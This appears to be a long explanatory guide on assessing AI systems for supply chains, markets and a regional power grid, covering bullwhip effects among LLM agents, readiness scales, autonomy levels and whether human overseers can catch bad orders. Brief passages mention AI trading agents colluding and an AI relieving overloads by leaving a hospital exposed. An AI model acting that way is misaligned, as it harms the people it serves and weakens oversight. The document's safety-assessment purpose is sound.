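Errors in logistics can grow without anything breaking. Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each keep one week's expected sales in stock, and each assumes that next week's orders will match this week's. Shoppers have been buying 100 cases a week and now buy 110. The retailer orders 110 to replace what it sold and 10 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler receives an order for 120 and does the same sum. Even if deliveries arrive at once, the orders look like this:

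| | Shoppers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |
| Week 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

A 10% rise in sales makes the factory more than double its production and then stop. Researchers call this the *bullwhip effect*. *MANGO Arena* (2026) lists three known causes besides forecasting: firms combine small orders into large batches, ask for more than they need when supplies are rationed, and stock up when prices change. It also cites an experiment in which the swings persisted even when people knew the pattern of demand and shared information.

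That experiment used the *beer game*, a classroom simulation from the 1960s with the same four roles. Each week, players decide only how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers want, and shipments usually take two weeks. Players pay for holding stock and for orders they cannot fill. People tend to forget the beer that is already on its way, so they order it again. Language models make the same mistake, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026).

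Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models. They ran the 25-week game 30 times per model with identical customer demand, which starts at 4 cases a week and then jumps to 8. For comparison they used results from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Without special instructions or training, GPT-5 mini ran the chain for 33% less than the students, and a small Chinese model, Qwen-3 4B, for 77% less. Costs still varied widely from one run to the next:

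| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

To find out where the variation came from, the researchers held demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more at the factory, and the differences grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip* and measure it by comparing how much one firm's orders vary across runs with how much its customer's do. If the variance doubles at each of three steps up the chain, the factory's is eight times the retailer's.

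Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, because the model kept making the same kind of mistake. Training on costs across the whole chain helped, as the last row shows. When each agent learned only from its own firm's costs, orders became slightly steadier, but extreme ones still occurred. This is discouraging for real supply chains, because separate firms rarely share their accounts.

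The experiment is much simpler than a warehouse network, with one product and four firms in a line. Stronger models than those tested also existed by late 2026, and one of them might do much better, since the choice of model affected performance more than anything else the researchers varied. An assessor should still ask for the worst run as well as the average, because GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average.

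Swings in supply chain orders take weeks to build, so people have time to question a strange order before it ships. They lose that advantage if every firm in the chain automates its ordering and nobody looks at the totals.

### Traders that act alike

Trading programs can also fail together even if they don't react to one another. Suppose 50 firms each hold 2,000 shares, and each firm's program has a 2% chance of selling them all in response to a certain piece of news. On average, one firm sells. The market in the opening example had bids for 10,000 shares, so five sellers would use up all the bids. If the programs decide independently, the chance that five or more sell is about 0.3%. If all 50 use the same model and respond identically, there is a 2% chance that every firm sells at once, putting 100,000 shares on a market with bids for 10,000.

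The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI-driven traders could come to hold similar positions, either because many firms use the same few models or data sets or because their designs converge. In a crisis they might all have to sell, each ignoring the effect of its sales on everyone else. The Bank also saw possible benefits, since better risk management could mean fewer firms have to sell in a panic, and more personalised investment products could make investors' holdings less alike.

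At the time, autonomous trading models did not appear to be widely used. The Bank's 2024 survey found that 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

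The Bank's tone has since become more urgent. In June 2026 its deputy governor, Breeden, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". By November, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

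At first sight, the experiments are less alarming than these warnings. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models in simulated markets based their trades more on what an asset was worth than people do, and did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do. In laboratory tests of herding, where each participant can follow private information or copy earlier traders, language models copied less than people did. Researchers could still induce them to herd by telling them to maximise profit.

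Traders can also end up on the same side of a trade without copying. The same simulated-market study found that the models' strategies varied less than people's. A market of calm, similar models could have fewer bubbles but still fall sharply if they all misread something and sold together. To test this, researchers would have to put many agents in one market and vary how much they have in common, because comparing one model with human behaviour can't settle the question.

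*Project Logos* (2026), a joint effort by the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, has language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the aim is to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

When systems share a model, a cascade may begin with many failures instead of one. If k failures happen at the start, the average total is k/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, one initial failure leads to a total of 2 on average, and 50 lead to 100. Neighbouring grid operators that buy the same switching AI should make this calculation together, since a flaw in the model could affect all their grids at once.

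### What the assessor should write down

The assessor needs to record two estimates, each with a range: the worst credible spread and the time to irreversible harm.

The *worst credible spread* is a size that a cascade would exceed only very rarely, and the assessor must specify how rarely. One in a thousand is a reasonable starting point, though a grid that supplies several large hospitals might need a stricter figure. The estimate should describe a bad day, when r is likely to be higher. Suppose the regional grid's records for storm days contain 200 outages in 60 cascades. Then 140 outages followed from others, and r = 140/200 = 0.7, nearly twice the figure for all days.

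The number of initial failures depends on how long the AI can go on making mistakes. With the twelve-minute delay from the previous section, it could send three bad orders before anyone stops it. If each order disconnects a line, the average total is 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 failures. With the same random variation as before, about one episode in a thousand would exceed 75 failures, nearly a fifth of the grid's 400 elements. The assessor should then convert the failure count into megawatts and customers, because 75 failures around a city do far more harm than 75 in open country.

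With only sixty cascades, r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The one-in-a-thousand size is about 45 failures if r is 0.6 and about 155 if r is 0.8. The record should therefore give the worst credible spread as "about 75, possibly 45 to 155" and include a note that the AI itself may push r higher. The simple model is also a poor guide at the upper end because it ignores the grid's boundaries and layout. Engineers should check the figure with a detailed simulation that includes voltage.

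The *time to irreversible harm* is the time between a wrong action and the point when reversing it no longer prevents the damage. In logistics, it may be several days, until the goods leave the warehouse. In a market, it can be seconds for a single trade and under an hour for a whole firm, as the trading company Knight Capital found in 2012. On the regional grid, it ends when the first overloaded line disconnects automatically.

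Here too the assessor should give a range for how long operators would have to respond, and base decisions on the short end. Ohio's operators had about an hour in 2003, but the Iberian cascade was over in about 90 seconds. Suppose the regional grid's protective equipment would disconnect a badly overloaded line in 30 seconds and a slightly overloaded one in ten minutes. Operators who need twelve minutes to respond would be too late either way, so the assessor should not count them as a safeguard against a bad switching order.

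## Place the system on a readiness scale

The worst credible spread and the time to irreversible harm describe the grid. The assessor also has to judge the AI's maturity. Engineers usually express this as a numbered level on a *readiness scale*, where each level requires stronger evidence than the one below.

### NASA's nine levels

NASA introduced *technology readiness levels* to compare technologies for space missions, and John Mankins described all nine in a 1995 white paper for the agency. According to *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), defence agencies and the European Commission later adopted the scale for buying and funding decisions. The right-hand column of the table below applies each level to the regional grid.

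| Level | What NASA requires | What it could mean for the regional grid's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has observed the basic principles | An analysis of how switching changes power flows |
| 2 | A concept for using them | A written proposal for an AI that picks switching actions |
| 3 | An experiment that shows the concept can work | A model relieves overloads on a small standard test grid |
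| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | The model, data feed and power-flow checks run together |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | They cope with recorded data from this grid, faulty readings included |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | The whole prototype runs in a detailed control-room simulator |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | The prototype runs in the control room on live data |
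| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The final version meets every written requirement and has its approvals |
| 9 | The system has proven itself in operation | It switches lines in regular service |

A technology moves up the scale when people show it working in a setting closer to real use, not when it scores better in the same setting. If the regional grid's AI used to clear 98% of simulated overloads and now clears 99.9%, it is still at level 6.

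An AI can reach a fairly high level without ever having opened a breaker or taken any other action. For level 7, Vasquez and colleagues accept evidence from a trial in shadow mode, where software records the AI's decisions without carrying them out.

NASA designed the scale mainly for hardware. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, so a successful demonstration is fairly good evidence of how the next use will go. An AI can do well throughout a field trial and then fail on the first input that differs from its training data. The nine levels also leave out the quality of that data and whether the staff understand the system.

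### Connections and people

A NASA level describes one technology, but the regional grid's AI can't act without measurements from the grid and a way to operate breakers. Forbes (2009), in *System Readiness Level Update*, warned that rating each technology separately gives no insight into the connections between them, where most complex systems fail. The Amazon outage fits this pattern, since it came from the way the Planner and the Enactors worked together.

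In *A System Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2008) proposed that engineers give each connection an *integration readiness level* from 1 to 9 and combine these with the technology levels into a single *system readiness level*. At integration level 1, engineers have only identified the connection. At level 3, the two sides can exchange information in a compatible form. At level 7, engineers have tested the connection thoroughly enough to rely on it, and at level 9 it has worked successfully in service.

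The people in the control room may be less ready than the equipment. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021 defines nine *human readiness levels*, which parallel NASA's technology readiness levels and rate how well a design suits the people who will use it. Level 4 requires modelling and also tests of parts of the job. Level 6 requires a demonstration of the full design in a realistic simulation or the real setting, and level 7 requires tests in the real setting with representative users. At level 9, people have used the system successfully across its whole range of conditions while someone monitors how they and the system perform together.

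Comparing the two scales can expose a problem early. If the regional grid's AI is at technology level 7 but human readiness level 4, its developers have put it in the control room before finding out whether dispatchers can work with it. Even a high human readiness level would not make those dispatchers quick enough to catch a bad switching order before an overloaded line disconnects.

### One system, two answers

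Suppose the regional grid's system has three components. The measurement system and the breaker controls have been in service for years and are at technology level 9. The AI that sits between them is at technology level 6. Its link to the measurement system is at integration level 7, but its link to the breaker controls is only at integration level 3.

Sauser's formula starts by dividing every level by nine, so that all the numbers lie between 0 and 1. Each component then gets a score. It is the average of the component's own level and, for each link, the link's level multiplied by the level of the component at the other end:

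- Measurement system: (1 + 7/9 × 6/9) / 2 = 0.76
- AI: (6/9 + 7/9 × 1 + 3/9 × 1) / 3 = 0.59
- Breaker controls: (1 + 3/9 × 6/9) / 2 = 0.61

The average of these three scores is 0.65, which is the system readiness level.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a much simpler rule, which gives a system the level of its lowest part. For these three components, that level is 6. This is close to the other method's result of 5.9 (0.65 of nine) only by coincidence. An assessor who also counted the links as parts would get 3.

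The dispute over Sauser's formula is about whether these levels can be used in arithmetic at all. They are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Level 6 is above level 3, but nobody has shown that it represents twice the readiness, or that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objected that several major defence programmes had adopted the measure without adequately scrutinising its mathematics. He also objected that multiplying and adding the levels makes the result look like a real quantity.

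In the regional grid example, suppose the company can afford only one improvement. It could develop the AI from level 6 to level 9 and leave the link to the breaker controls at 3, or raise that link from 3 to 7 and leave the AI at 6. Sauser's formula gives 61/81, or about 0.75, in both cases. It therefore doesn't distinguish a proven AI whose orders reach the breakers through a barely tested connection from an AI that has a well-tested connection but has never left the simulator. The tie also depends on the spacing between levels, which nobody has measured. If level 3 counts as 2.5, which leaves the order of the levels unchanged, improving the link scores higher. If level 6 counts as 5.5 instead, improving the AI scores higher.

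The weakest-part rule avoids this because it compares levels without adding them. It loses some information, since a system with one part at level 6 gets the same result as a system with ten parts at that level. If the assessor includes links, the rule also assumes that level 6 for a link is comparable with level 6 for a component. For a safety decision, these faults matter less than letting two mature components hide an immature connection. The assessor can write down all five numbers and act on the lowest.

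### Levels made for machine learning

Lavin and colleagues had worked on both spacecraft and machine learning. They considered NASA's full process overkill for most AI but thought AI developers were too hasty, often testing a model on a few tidy data sets before connecting it to a larger product. Their scale has ten levels, from 0 to 9.

At level 0, researchers work out the idea and its mathematics. At level 1 they run small experiments on sample data, and quick, messy code is acceptable. At level 2 they test the model in a simulation and write down formal requirements and how they will check them. At level 3 they bring the code up to prototype standard. Level 4 requires real data from the intended use, because noisy measurements reveal problems that don't appear in clean research data. At level 5 the research team hands the work to a broader group that will turn it into a product. At level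 6 developers write product-quality code and check how the model copes when the data changes. They connect it to the surrounding systems at level 7, put the complete system through its final tests at level 8, and run it with continuous monitoring at level 9.

Lavin's level numbers do not match NASA's. In Vasquez and colleagues' comparison, Lavin's level 4 corresponds to NASA's level 5, and Lavin's level 5 to NASA's level 6. A vendor who quotes a level should therefore name the scale.

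A project must pass a review before leaving each level, and the panel grows as the work gets closer to use. A research supervisor is enough at level 0. Fellow researchers review level 1, engineers join at level 3, and by level 5 the review has to establish that everyone with a stake in the product agrees on its requirements. A short document called a TRL Card goes with the project and records the team's work, its assumptions and the ethical concerns it found. For the regional grid, dispatchers should join the panel by level 4, when real data arrives, because they know which readings tend to be wrong.

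The scale also has planned returns to lower levels, which Lavin and colleagues call *switchbacks*. For instance, work often splits at the end of level 2, where part of it continues towards an application and part returns to research. If the AI mishandled a stuck sensor in recorded data from the regional grid, the team would go back to its simulation, add stuck sensors and work back up through the levels. On an ordinary project plan this would look like a delay, and people would be tempted to avoid it.

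Browne and Bailey, who write about military AI, kept the idea of stages but added five minimum standards. *Alignment* means that the AI's behaviour stays within its operators' goals and limits. The regional grid's AI would fail this standard if it learned to relieve overloads by leaving a hospital with a single supply line. *Justified confidence* is trust that rests on test results from many conditions, including ones meant to break the system. *Governance* covers who is accountable, who tracks changes to the model and who can shut it off. *Data readiness* means that the training and test data represent the conditions the AI will meet. A grid AI trained on three mild winters would lack data on severe ones. *Human readiness* means that the staff know the AI's limits and have procedures for working with it.

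A system must reach an acceptable standard in all five, so excellent test results cannot make up for untrained staff. But Browne and Bailey set no numerical pass marks, and they accept that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgment. They would also let a system into service with one standard only partly met if the need were urgent and commanders knew about the shortfall. A grid company should be stricter, since almost any summer peak can seem urgent to a company short of capacity.

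Vasquez and colleagues report that case studies in an earlier paper found commercially mature systems, at NASA's level 9, that scored as low as level 1 on a scale using the same five standards. A system can't move up that scale until it meets the minimum in each area, so a product with years of sales can still score near the bottom. However, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), the earlier paper, describes the systems it scored as "hypothetical". The scores are therefore judgments by the scale's inventors about their own examples, not measurements of products that failed in use. They show that the two scales can disagree completely, but not how often real products would get such different results.

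### The workbook for utilities

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has written a readiness guide for electric utilities. The *Cognito Framework Workbook*, by Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), takes a company through five steps: identify a business problem, choose a use of AI that addresses it, examine the company's readiness, plan the work and choose safeguards. The laboratory's current web page, *Cognito*, covers the same steps but uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, so a reader may not at first recognise it as the same framework.

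The workbook rates each AI use in its catalogue in two ways. It rates maturity across the industry as Ready Now, Emerging or Future State, and the consequences of failure as low, moderate, high or highest. AI that automatically reroutes power in real time is rated Future State, which means it has no significant operational deployments and is typically more than three to five years from widespread adoption. It also has the highest consequence rating, because a wrong decision could cause cascading failures before anyone could check it.

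That entry is so serious because nobody reviews an action beforehand, and nobody would review the regional grid's switching orders either. A vendor might argue for a milder rating because the entry describes systems that act within seconds and the grid's AI would decide only every five minutes, but this is a weak argument when the orders would still go unreviewed.

Similar switching calculations appear elsewhere in the catalogue with much lower ratings. AI that plans switching sequences for maintenance has a low consequence rating and is Ready Now or Emerging, since people have plenty of time to review the plan. AI that works out switching sequences during an outage is Emerging, with a high consequence rating. A company could therefore cite a mature planning tool as evidence that AI switching is ready, even though people caught the planning tool's mistakes. The assessor should rate the AI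 for the authority it will have.

The workbook's risk score has the same problem as Sauser's formula. A team rates nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and adds the ratings, and a total of 15 or less counts as low risk. Suppose a faulty switching order could kill a line worker. The team gives 5 for safety, 4 for reputation, 3 for cost, 3 for equipment damage and 0 for everything else. The total is 15, so the team can skip the deeper analysis that the workbook requires for medium and high scores. A careful team would notice that the catalogue's consequence rating contradicts this result. Using the worst single rating to decide whether to do the deeper analysis would be safer.

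The questions are the most useful part of the workbook because a company that cannot answer them has found a gap before buying anything. Jones and colleagues ask where the AI's authority ends, how quickly staff would notice unreliable output and what would happen if the AI became unavailable.

### What a high level leaves out

A readiness level is mostly a record of development. It shows the most demanding setting in which a technology has worked, but not how often it failed there. A technology can reach NASA's level 9 with a successful mission, whereas the regional grid's AI would make 288 decisions a day. Two systems at level 9 could have very different rates of harmful action.

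The levels are even less informative about how a technology affects the systems around it. NASA's requirements concern whether the technology works. Integration levels rate the connections, but a level 9 link to the breaker controls would transmit a bad switching order as reliably as a good one. Cognito's consequence ratings cover cascades, but only for a general type of AI, not for a particular grid. None of these scales would show the assessor that the AI had used up the operators' spare margin and raised the propagation rate from 0.375 to 0.5.

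Widespread use can raise both a system's readiness rating and its danger. Cognito rates a technology as Ready Now once many utilities have deployed it and report benefits. If five neighbouring grid operators buy the same switching AI, each can cite the other four as evidence of maturity, even though sharing a model exposes them all to the same flaw.

Software also changes after it reaches a readiness level. A new pump of the same design can reasonably keep the old pump's rating, but a retrained model may behave differently in situations that nobody retested. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI that was ready at deployment can later become "un-ready". Jones and colleagues ask how often a utility will retrain its model and how it will test each update, but leave the answer to the utility. Vasquez and colleagues set a firmer rule that when developers rework a system already in service, the whole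 system takes the current level of the reworked part, and a ready-made model gets no credit for its earlier maturity.

Under that rule, a retrained version of the regional grid's AI would start at level 5 or 6, depending on whether it had passed its tests on recorded data alone or in the simulator too. It would then have to repeat the control-room trial. If the company retrained the model every month and the trial took three months, no version would finish its trial before the next one arrived, and the AI would never get past level 6. Retraining less often would solve this but leave the AI relying on older data about the grid. The company could also agree in advance on a shorter trial for minor changes, such as a corrected line rating. Retraining the whole model should not count as minor, because nobody can list everything it changes.

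The rule should also cover changes outside the model, like the new pricing rule that Swissgrid's autopilot faced. On the regional grid, a new power station or a changed protection setting could make the evidence for the AI's readiness level outdated.

### Why engineers still use them

Defenders of readiness scales make more modest claims than these criticisms might suggest. Lavin and colleagues wanted a "lingua franca" for teams that otherwise misunderstand each other, and Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009) hoped integration levels would give government and industry a common vocabulary. A vendor can call almost anything "production-ready", but if it has to claim level 7, the grid operator can ask which prototype ran in which control room, and for how long.

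People don't always assign the same levels, though. Vasquez and colleagues built RAIL, a set of language-model agents that rates written descriptions of AI projects, and compared several ways of rating ten graduate theses. When a single model used NASA's original scale, the average was 4.7. When the same model used a version adapted for AI, the average rose to 6.2, and two theses moved from level 4 to level 7. In one case, the model gave level 7 partly because an algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. RAIL used its own scale, separate agents that looked for gaps, and a fixed rule that took the lowest result. Its average was 4.5. These differences show that a level means little without the name of the scale and the evidence behind it. They don't show which ratings were right, because no human experts had rated the theses.

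The stronger defence is that scales make it harder to skip steps. Lavin and colleagues say that teams without such a process often skip level 5, the handover from researchers to the people who will build and run the product. Jones and colleagues describe an unnamed utility that wanted AI to help plan outages at its power plants. Before anyone wrote code, answering the readiness questions showed that the data it needed were scattered across several systems in inconsistent formats, and that the company's agreements did not authorise the ChatGPT-based approach it had planned. The team dealt with the data problems, switched to an approved service and finished its proof of concept on schedule. Jones and colleagues are describing their own laboratory's method, and nobody knows what would have happened without it, but enthusiastic teams tend to find such problems late.

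Readiness levels are therefore better grounds for refusing an AI system permission to act than for granting it. The regional grid's assessor can already write "AI, technology level 6, simulator only; link to breaker controls, integration level 3", along with the model version and the date. That is enough to keep the AI away from the breakers for now, though it could still advise the people who operate them. As part of a wider plan for research on safety-critical AI, New Lines Institute (2026) proposed that a US working group consider Autonomy Readiness Levels for uses outside defence, which might eventually be more useful for deciding whether to grant permission.

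## Decide how much authority the AI gets and what stays with people

The regional grid's AI does not control the breakers for now, but it could still do much of the dispatchers' other work. It could gather data, recommend switching orders, send them once a dispatcher approves or, one day, send them without approval. An *autonomy level* specifies which parts of deciding, approving and acting fall to an AI system and which fall to people. Several industries have arranged such levels into ranked scales.

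### What the ladders divide

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own AI agents, traces these ladders back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything and assigns one number to a whole system.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rate automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. On the regional grid, these are reading the measurements, calculating the flows, choosing a switching order and moving the breaker. TenneT's planning tool automates the analysis and part of the choice but leaves the breakers to people.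 The protective equipment on a line automates all four, for one narrow purpose. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by how it affects the people who work with it, and treat reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions as secondary. A grid assessor would have to give the consequences of a wrong decision at least equal weight.

Railways use five grades of automation, numbered 0 to 4. At grade 0, a driver runs the train on sight. At grade 1, the driver still drives, but equipment stops the train if it passes a stop signal or exceeds the speed limit. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations while a driver watches the track and handles problems. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an attendant, and grade 4 needs no staff on board. The grades depend largely on who is there when something goes wrong. Grade 4 works best on closed metro lines, often with doors along the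 platform edge, where engineers have removed most of what a driver would watch for, but they can't isolate a regional power grid from storms in the same way.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI systems into three levels by how much authority the AI has. In its March 2024 guidance, a person at Level 1 makes every decision and carries out every action, with the AI supplying information (1A) or helping to choose (1B). At Level 2, the AI can choose and carry out actions, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. Tasks are divided in advance (2A) or during the work (2B). At Level 3, the AI has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or not involved at all (3B). A draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the guidance to Level 3.

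*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3, where the agent leads but asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an emergency off-switch.

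The table applies each ladder to two versions of the regional grid.

| Ladder | A dispatcher approves every order | The AI sends orders alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Reading and analysis automatic, choice shared, breaker moves only after approval | All four functions automatic |
| Railway grades | No close match | Grade 2, if dispatchers watch and can take over |
| EASA | 1B if the dispatcher sends the order, 2A if the software does | 2A or 3A, depending on whether override works |
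| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 5, if dispatchers can only switch it off |

Approval is low on EASA's scale but second from the top on the one by Feng and colleagues, who describe the approver's role as fairly passive and best suited to lower-stakes decisions. A vendor could also misapply the last column by calling an AI that sends its own orders Level 2 because the dispatcher has an override button. But if an overloaded line disconnects before anyone can use the button, the dispatcher does not have the control that Level 2 requires, so the system is at Level 3.

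### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that it need not rise with the agent's capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. They propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and setting. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level, and that body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or a different setting would require renewal, though a minor update could go through faster. For the regional grid, retraining the model or adding a new link to the breakers would require renewal.

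A certificate of this kind would show that the AI asks for approval when it should, but not that its orders are sound or that the people approving them pay attention.

The proposed test also has a problem. Testers first run the agent with no help and class it as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, they keep adding help until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs, so a capable agent could be classed as level 5 even if its developers had made it ask permission every time. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design choice.

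*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an AI's autonomy from its permission to take particular actions. An AI might be allowed to propose switching any line on the grid but not to switch one itself. The paper's highest level of autonomy, above acting alone, lets an agent delegate authority to other agents. A grid company that uses language-model agents should state explicitly whether they may delegate, because otherwise a dispatcher may not know which program sent an order.

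### Expand in stages, draw a fixed line or decide by task

Under *staged autonomy*, an operator starts an AI in an advisory role and gives it more authority as evidence accumulates. EASA notes that most of the aviation industry plans to proceed this way. The best argument for it is that laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that happens in service, so people have to learn some of it in service, and they should do so while mistakes still do little harm. But keeping an AI in an advisory role permanently can mean losing savings. Swissgrid's balancing tool saved money only after people no longer had to carry out its advice.

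A weakness of expanding the AI's authority in stages is that the record from each stage reflects both the AI and the people supervising it. If dispatchers reject 30 bad proposals in a year, the grid's safety record looks excellent, but it isn't evidence that the AI should be allowed to send those proposals itself. The operator needs a record of the rejected proposals, though even that omits the bad ones nobody recognised. In addition to using stages, EASA will refuse machine learning in the most safety-critical functions, whatever the level of autonomy, until the industry has more experience.

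The second position sets fixed limits based on how critical the control system is. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) would prohibit generative AI, the kind that produces text or other content, from acting alone in the most critical systems, where a human "command broker" must make the final decision. The operator also stays in charge at medium criticality, and generative AI may take limited autonomous action only at the lowest level. The highest class covers any system whose misuse or malfunction could cause a cascading outage, including the regional grid's breakers. The International Society of Automation published the briefing, though not as its official position. It came from a working group of control-system suppliers, with participants from the North American grid reliability body NERC and Idaho National Laboratory.

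Under the same criteria, machine learning can act autonomously at every level of criticality, subject to testing. If the regional grid's AI were a trained model that picks from a list of switching actions, it could act alone, whereas a dispatcher would have to approve every order from a language model picking from the same list, even though both could give the same worst order.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) assigns oversight by task and describes four modes. In full automation, the AI acts without routine human involvement, inside preset safety limits. With a human *on the loop*, the AI acts while a supervisor watches and can take over. With a human *in the loop*, the AI can't proceed without approval. With a human *in command*, people set the goals, limits and rules, and the AI works only within them. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure to use several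 modes at once and to switch between them.

This is closer to how control rooms work than setting a single level for a whole system, but the paper's examples conflict on the regional grid. One would require human approval for reconfiguring a network, because errors can do major harm. Another would allow full automation to prevent cascading failures where people are physically too slow, provided safeguards make it safe. A switching order that relieves an overload reconfigures the network and may also prevent a cascade. The paper is conceptual and has no experiment to settle which rule should take precedence.

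### Does repeatable output make a system safe?

The suppliers base their fixed line on determinism, which means that a program always gives the same output for the same input. The working group considers machine learning capable of this but generative AI too variable, so a successful test of generative AI is poor evidence about the next run.

One of the group's own fictional stories undermines the rule. An operator named Jim has to decide how much power a charging station for electric cars may draw. He relies on a forecast from a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method that gives repeatable answers once trained. The forecast is wrong, and the local line disconnects, cutting power to the area. The story can't show how often this happens, but in it the outage occurs even though the software is of the kind the group trusts and a human makes the decision. The program that sold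 futures during the 2010 flash crash also followed a fixed rule.

The regional grid's AI responds the same way to the same conditions, so if it mishandles a particular combination of flows, it will do so every time that combination occurs.

Variable output can also be harmless. Suppose any of three switching orders would relieve an overload and leave the grid able to survive any single failure. An AI that picks one of the three at random is unpredictable but not dangerous. Developers can also make a language model much more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next word. The model would then usually give the same order for the same readings, but its response to readings outside the tests would be no easier to predict. On a grid with 400 elements, there are 79,800 ways for two of them to be out of service, even without counting different levels of demand.

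The suppliers have a point that repeatable models are easier to test. If a model sends a bad order in 1% of runs from identical readings, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas a repeatable model needs only one run. Variation can also spread in a coupled system, as it did between the language models that ran the simulated beer supply chain. But according to the briefing, machine learning can keep adjusting while in use, and a model that does this may respond differently to the same readings next month. An operator who wants repeatability therefore has to freeze the model, whatever kind it is.

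The briefing also describes how nuclear engineers dealt with an earlier version of this problem. The software in newer digital controls ran well past 20,000 lines, which some experts consider the limit for proving mathematically that a program does only what its designers intended. The industry allowed the software, but for certain extremely high-impact systems, engineers enclosed the controls in a simple logic device they could test completely. A similar device could enclose a generative model, and safety would then depend far more on the device than on whether the model's output varies.

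A fixed line is still practical because a company under pressure finds it hard to bargain away. The briefing retells a speculative story in which grid operators find AI tools useful, come to depend on them, and then let them control breakers because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. Each step would look reasonable to the people taking it. A grid company could therefore adopt a fixed line as policy, but it should base the line on what the AI can do to the grid and how well engineers can check its orders.

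### Is there time for a person to catch the mistake?

A person can stop a bad order before the AI sends it or reverse it afterwards, and these two safeguards run on different clocks.

If a bad order overloaded a line on the regional grid, the line would disconnect before dispatchers could diagnose the order and reverse it. A human on the loop is therefore no safeguard against such an order.

If a dispatcher must approve an order before it goes out, the review has to fit within the time available to fix the original problem. Suppose a slight overload will disconnect a line in ten minutes. The AI reads the grid every five minutes, so it may notice the overload five minutes late. If its calculations take one minute and a dispatcher needs three to check the proposal, the order goes out after nine minutes at worst. That leaves one minute, which is just enough to move the breaker and confirm that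 it moved.

A severe overload disconnects the line in 30 seconds, too fast for the dispatcher to respond. This AI checks the line every five minutes, so even if its calculations were instant, it would catch a 30-second overload only one time in ten. People being too slow is therefore not enough to justify letting it act alone. The real defences against a severe overload are spare capacity left beforehand and protective equipment that responds automatically.

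Dispatchers often have more time than either case suggests. If the grid breaks the N-1 rule but nothing is overloaded yet, the dispatcher has until the next failure to act. That failure could come at any moment, but on most days it won't come within the three minutes a check takes. Dispatchers can also approve orders in advance, such as opening a specific breaker if a certain line overloads tomorrow afternoon. Grids already use simple automatic schemes of this kind. The grid may differ from what the dispatcher expected, so the software still has to check the order against current conditions before sending it.

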